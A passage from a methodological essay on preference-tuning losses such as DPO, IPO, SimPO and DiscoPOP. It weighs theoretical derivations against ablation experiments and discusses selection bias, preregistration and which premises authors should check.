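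Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found larger differences between methods on new kinds of text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. KTO won 51.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, DPO 38.3% and ORPO 35.3%. When they trained on news articles, using a larger model's summaries as the preferred responses, the win rates rose to 83.0%, 78.5% and 82.4%. Changing the data improved each method by more than 30 points, about twice the largest gap between the methods, but made the summaries less varied.

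### What an ablation can test

These experiments compare models trained with different losses, so they can't help anyone choose between derivations of the same loss. If DPO scored 10 points above every other loss, the reward, token-level, regret and classification derivations of it would all fit that result equally well.

An ablation can test a premise if dropping the premise changes the loss. All four derivations include a KL penalty, which introduces the reference model. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, yet after tuning they did about as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An explicit reference term was therefore unnecessary in that setting. This doesn't show that a model can safely move far from its starting point, because Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed fairly close to the reference model anyway, which they attribute partly to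 small learning rates. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1–5% of the data for the supervised stage, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference model.

SimPO also changes several parts of DPO at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing the reference model. A cleaner experiment would add a reference model to SimPO and keep the length normalisation and target margin. But each version would still need its own tuning, because adding a reference model changes the scale of the scores.

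Tuning can also remove the difference that an ablation is meant to test. IPO's squared loss sets a finite target for the gap between log-ratios. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for IPO was 0.001, which puts that target at 500. When the gap is 100, IPO's gradient with respect to the gap is still 80% of its starting size, and DPO's, at its best $\beta$ of 0.003, is 85%. The two losses treat pairs almost identically at gaps of this size, so their similar scores are weak evidence about whether IPO's finite target is useful.

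## How to weigh theory supplied afterwards against experiments

Controlled comparisons show how well a loss performs with the models and data tested. A derivation applies wherever its premises hold, but researchers rarely check whether they do. Some see derivations as a safeguard when experiments cover few settings, while others want authors to label untested explanations as speculation. A compromise is to use theory and experiments for different purposes.

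### First principles as a safeguard

Zhou and colleagues want every preference loss to be based on axioms about good forecasting and human choice. They worry that developers who find the Bradley–Terry model too restrictive will abandon any link to human choice. They consider this risky because language models have so many uses.

The main argument for this position is that theory can cover more cases than experiments do. An experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model may provide little evidence about a model a hundred times larger, while a theorem about all strictly increasing losses holds for both. A theory can also rule out a bad loss before anyone trains a model with it.

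The protection this gives depends on how much the theory rules out. Zhou and colleagues show that their framework covers SimPO's division by length. The single probability closest to those of the separate tokens, as measured by KL divergence, is their geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, it is 0.25. Another divergence gives a correction that grows with the number of tokens, as in R-DPO. The theory permits both corrections and doesn't predict which will train a better model.

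*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) has a similar weakness. It classifies reinforcement learning methods by whether they change the probability of a sequence of actions or its reward, and suggests that gaps in this classification could guide new methods. But the objective contains only those two factors, so any change to it fits the classification, including changes that make training worse.

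Zhou and colleagues concede that a normative theory "can only deliver on its premises". We can therefore rely on the protection it offers only as far as the evidence supports those premises.

### Untested explanations as speculation

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that papers often present speculation as explanation. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network. Its inventors wrote that it helps by reducing changes in the distribution of those signals during training, but did not say how to measure the changes. Later papers repeated the explanation as fact, although other research suggested that it might be wrong.

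They also criticise theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claim. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used optimiser, included a convergence proof for convex losses, although the paper was mainly about training with non-convex losses. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, but Adam's strong experimental results did not depend on it.

As a better example, Lipton and Steinhardt cite the paper on dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, but only in a section called "Motivation".

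In a paper on DPO, the algebra from premises to loss is a proof and doesn't need to be marked as speculative. The claim that DPO works because labellers choose by reward is speculative, and an author can easily state it separately from the proof.

Lipton and Steinhardt raise several objections to their own advice. A breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. High standards could also delay unusual ideas. They therefore offer their recommendations as strong heuristics and would rather authors break them than withhold an idea.

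However, some claims can be established without an experiment. For example, we can tell from the DPO loss formula alone that the loss stays the same when both log-ratios fall by the same amount.

### Separate jobs for theory and experiments

On the third view, theorists propose losses and work out their limits, and experimenters measure which ones perform best. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) is an example. Theory provides a family of losses, each defined by a mirror map, a function that determines how to measure the distance between policies. The researchers searched this family using MuJoCo, a simulator of moving bodies, and then used the result to train language models.

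Dividing the work between theory and experiment is a sensible default, but their roles overlap. Theory predicted that DPO would ignore its KL penalty when labels are unanimous, and experiments have revealed limits that no theorist predicted. The division also doesn't help a developer who must choose a loss before anyone has run the relevant experiment.

### DiscoPOP, a loss found by search

If theory is needed to propose good losses, a loss from an automated search should do badly. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write losses as computer code. They showed it existing losses with their scores, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each new proposal, and reported the resulting MT-Bench score back to GPT-4. After about 100 losses, they chose one that also did well on other tests and named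 it DiscoPOP. For margin $m$, it is

$$(1-s)\log(1+e^{-m}) + s\,e^{-m},\qquad s=\sigma(m/0.05).$$

DiscoPOP's loss is close to DPO's logistic loss when the margin is negative and to the exponential loss when it is positive. The search relied partly on theory, because DiscoPOP keeps DPO's margin, whose log-ratios come from the KL penalty, and only the function applied to that margin has no derivation.

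DiscoPOP performed about as well as DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat GPT-4's answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO, with standard errors of about 1 point. Corrected for length, the rates were 14.8% and 12.8%, but a DPO model that Hugging Face had already released scored 14.7%. On summaries, DPO was slightly ahead, 88.3% to 87.6%.

But DiscoPOP's loss has a slope of +0.78 at a margin of 0, where every pair starts, whereas DPO's has a slope of −0.5. DiscoPOP's loss rises between margins of about −0.12 and 0.07, so a small step on a single pair initially favours the rejected response. The margin would settle at −0.12 unless updates from other pairs carried it past 0.07. Passing that point requires a gap of 1.4 between the log-ratios at $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the search, and 7.2 at $\beta=0.01$.

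Lu and colleagues saw training fail at $\beta=0.01$, where a model meant to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones. They suspect that it was stuck in a local minimum. Training also collapsed at $\beta=2.5$ and above. They noticed the unusual slope at the start only when they analysed the finished loss, and suggested that it might even help.

Another problem appears when people are evenly divided between two answers. The average DPO loss is then lowest at a margin of 0, which keeps the reference model's relative odds. The average DiscoPOP loss is lowest at margins of 0.48 and −0.48, and at $\beta=0.05$ either one changes those odds by a factor of about 15,000.

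Zhou and colleagues' framework requires the loss to fall whenever the margin rises, which excludes DiscoPOP. This is a good argument for theory as a safeguard, although a plot of the loss or a short calculation is enough to find DiscoPOP's problem without any theory of human choice. The same rule also excludes IPO, which did about as well as DPO once Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned both, so breaking the rule is a reason to examine a loss rather than reject it.

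DiscoPOP scored well without a derivation, but the lack of one left developers without an explanation of what the loss's minimum means or which values of $\beta$ are safe. Analysis after the search could provide much of that explanation.

### What one ablation is worth

Suppose a researcher trains five models with DPO and five with a variant, changing only the random seed within each group. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{4/5+4/5}$, or 1.26 points.

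The variant scores 2 points higher. If its true gain is 2, this is the most likely result. If its true gain is 0, the result is less likely by a factor of

$$e^{2^2/(2\times1.6)} = e^{1.25} \approx 3.5.$$

The experiment's result is 3.5 times as likely if the gain is 2 as it is if there is no gain. If a gain of 2 had a probability of 0.2 beforehand, and no gain was the only alternative, the result raises that probability to 0.47.

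In the earlier invented example, three derivations with mostly shared premises raised the odds that a loss was good by a factor of only 1.67, so even this small experiment is stronger evidence than several related derivations. With the same average gain, ten seeds per group would give a factor of 12, and twenty would give about 150. Adding derivations from the same premises can't strengthen the evidence the way adding seeds does.

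These factors assume that the researcher chose the variant before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that the researcher tries several variants, each with its own DPO runs, and reports only that the best gain was 2 points. The last column of the table compares the hypothesis that one variant has a true gain of 2 points with the hypothesis that none has any gain.

| Variants tried | Average best gain if none is better | Chance of a best gain of at least 2 if none is better | Factor in favour of one being better |
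|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 44% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 69% | 0.7 |

If the best of 20 variants shows a gain of 2, that is weak evidence that none of them is better, because a real gain of 2 would usually have produced a higher top score.

The averages in the table follow a formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which multiplies the noise by the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws (1.87 for $N=20$). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) instead uses $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is too high for small $N$ and would give 3.1 points here rather than 2.4. If all variants share one set of DPO runs, as in Li's comparison of 20 losses, the average best gain from chance alone is about 1.7 points.

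The DiscoPOP search shows the same effect. DBAQL, the loss with the highest MT-Bench score, beat DPO on that test by 7.98 to 7.89. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 11.4%, compared with 12.8% for DPO. DiscoPOP ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven new losses that Lu and colleagues listed. They picked it partly for its results on the later tests, so those tests are no longer an independent check of it.

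The remedy is to test the chosen variant again. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that using separate data to choose a winner and to measure its performance brings the bias close to zero, though it leaves less data for each step. For preference losses, this means new training runs with new seeds.

New seeds don't remove luck in the choice of test questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that selection inflates the top score by 0.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. Seven of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025 were smaller than that. A retest should therefore also use new questions where possible.

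### Conditions no experiment has covered

Theory should count for more when a developer wants to train a much larger model or use a new kind of data. Suppose the five-seed experiment used a small model, and that a gain of 2 points was 50% likely beforehand for each of the small model and a larger one. Suppose too that there is a 50% chance that the larger model behaves like the small one, and that otherwise their results are unrelated. The experiment's factor of 3.5 then shrinks to 1.8 for the larger model, or to 1.2 if the chance of similar behaviour is only 20%. In the second case, a derivation worth a factor of 1.5 could carry more weight than the experiment, provided its premises are just as plausible for the larger model.

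A larger model can represent more policies, which makes the assumption of a flexible model more plausible. But size doesn't solve DPO's problem with unanimous labels or help with preferences that can't be represented by scoring each response separately.

Changing the type of training data can change which derivation applies. If a developer replaces human comparisons with pairs of responses, one from a strong model and one from a weak model, the classification derivation fits better than those based on human choice.

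Theory is most reliable here for identifying what a loss cannot do. It is less reliable for predicting benchmark scores, because those also depend on tuning, answer formats and training length. For example, DiscoPOP had not been tested at $\beta=0.01$ when the search ended. Developers could have used the formula to find the local minimum, but not to predict how many reviews would come out negative.

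### Practices for authors and reviewers

Stating predictions in advance makes an experiment more informative. Suppose true gains from new losses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the five-seed experiment shows a gain of 2 points. If the theory predicted only that the change would have some effect, this result favours the theory over no effect by 1.3 to 1. The ratio rises to 2.4 to 1 if the theory predicted an improvement of unknown size, and to 3.5 to 1 if it predicted a gain of exactly 2 points.

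Preregistration means publishing hypotheses and plans before running a study. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, even when they look like tests of a hypothesis. They want researchers who test a hypothesis to write a detailed protocol first. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that researchers who can't fix every setting beforehand can register their tuning procedure instead. For a preference loss, that would include the values of $\beta$ to try and the rule for choosing among them.

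*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the objection that researchers may neglect exploration if preregistered papers gain prestige. But researchers need to register a plan only for the final retest, not for a search like the one for DiscoPOP. The plan should include enough runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain at the usual 5% significance level takes about 17 seeds per group.

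Removing the term that a theory adds shows whether that term contributes to performance. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed parts of GRPO one at a time. Training became unstable without negative feedback on bad answers, but stayed stable without clipping or the ratios between new and old probabilities. The simplified method beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks were independent, the simplified method would still win at least 17 tasks 12% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the removed parts are unnecessary than that removing them helps.

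Authors should check the algebra before they pay for an ablation. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had AI agents develop 63 variants of GRPO and explain why they worked. One variant scored 3.1 points higher than GRPO, and the explanation credits "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(r^2)-\mathrm{mean}(r)^2}.$$

This is another way of writing the standard deviation that GRPO already uses. The two versions differ only in small constants that prevent division by zero. The variant also changed the penalty for badly formatted answers and a setting that controls randomness, so the gain must come from those changes, the constants or chance. Xia and colleagues describe their explanations as hypotheses.

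If a new derivation leaves the loss unchanged, it adds no term that an experiment could remove. Researchers who propose one can instead state what it predicts about the trained model, such as how well the model's token scores rank unfinished answers.

Reviewers can reward these practices by asking, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether they would have accepted a paper if it had been less thorough. A paper that reports one simple improvement and two negative results should do better in review than one that gets the same gain by combining three ideas without ablations.

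**Reporting which premises the authors checked** tells readers where a derivation applies. For DPO, useful checks include the following.

| Premise | Possible check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit one score per response | collect all three comparisons for some sets of three responses | no reward function can match people's choices exactly |
| The data cover the likely responses | have labellers compare the trained model's answers with those in the data | training may have moved probability to responses that nobody judged |
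| The model is flexible enough | train again with some kinds of pair weighted more heavily | the choice of pairs affects which policy the model learns |
| Training gets close to the minimum | track the loss and margins, and continue some runs for longer | results about the best policy may not describe the trained model |

The first two checks require new labels and the third requires more training. Tracking margins takes almost no extra work, because DPO code already calculates them. Also recording the log-probabilities of preferred responses would reveal likelihood displacement, which can't be detected from the margins alone.
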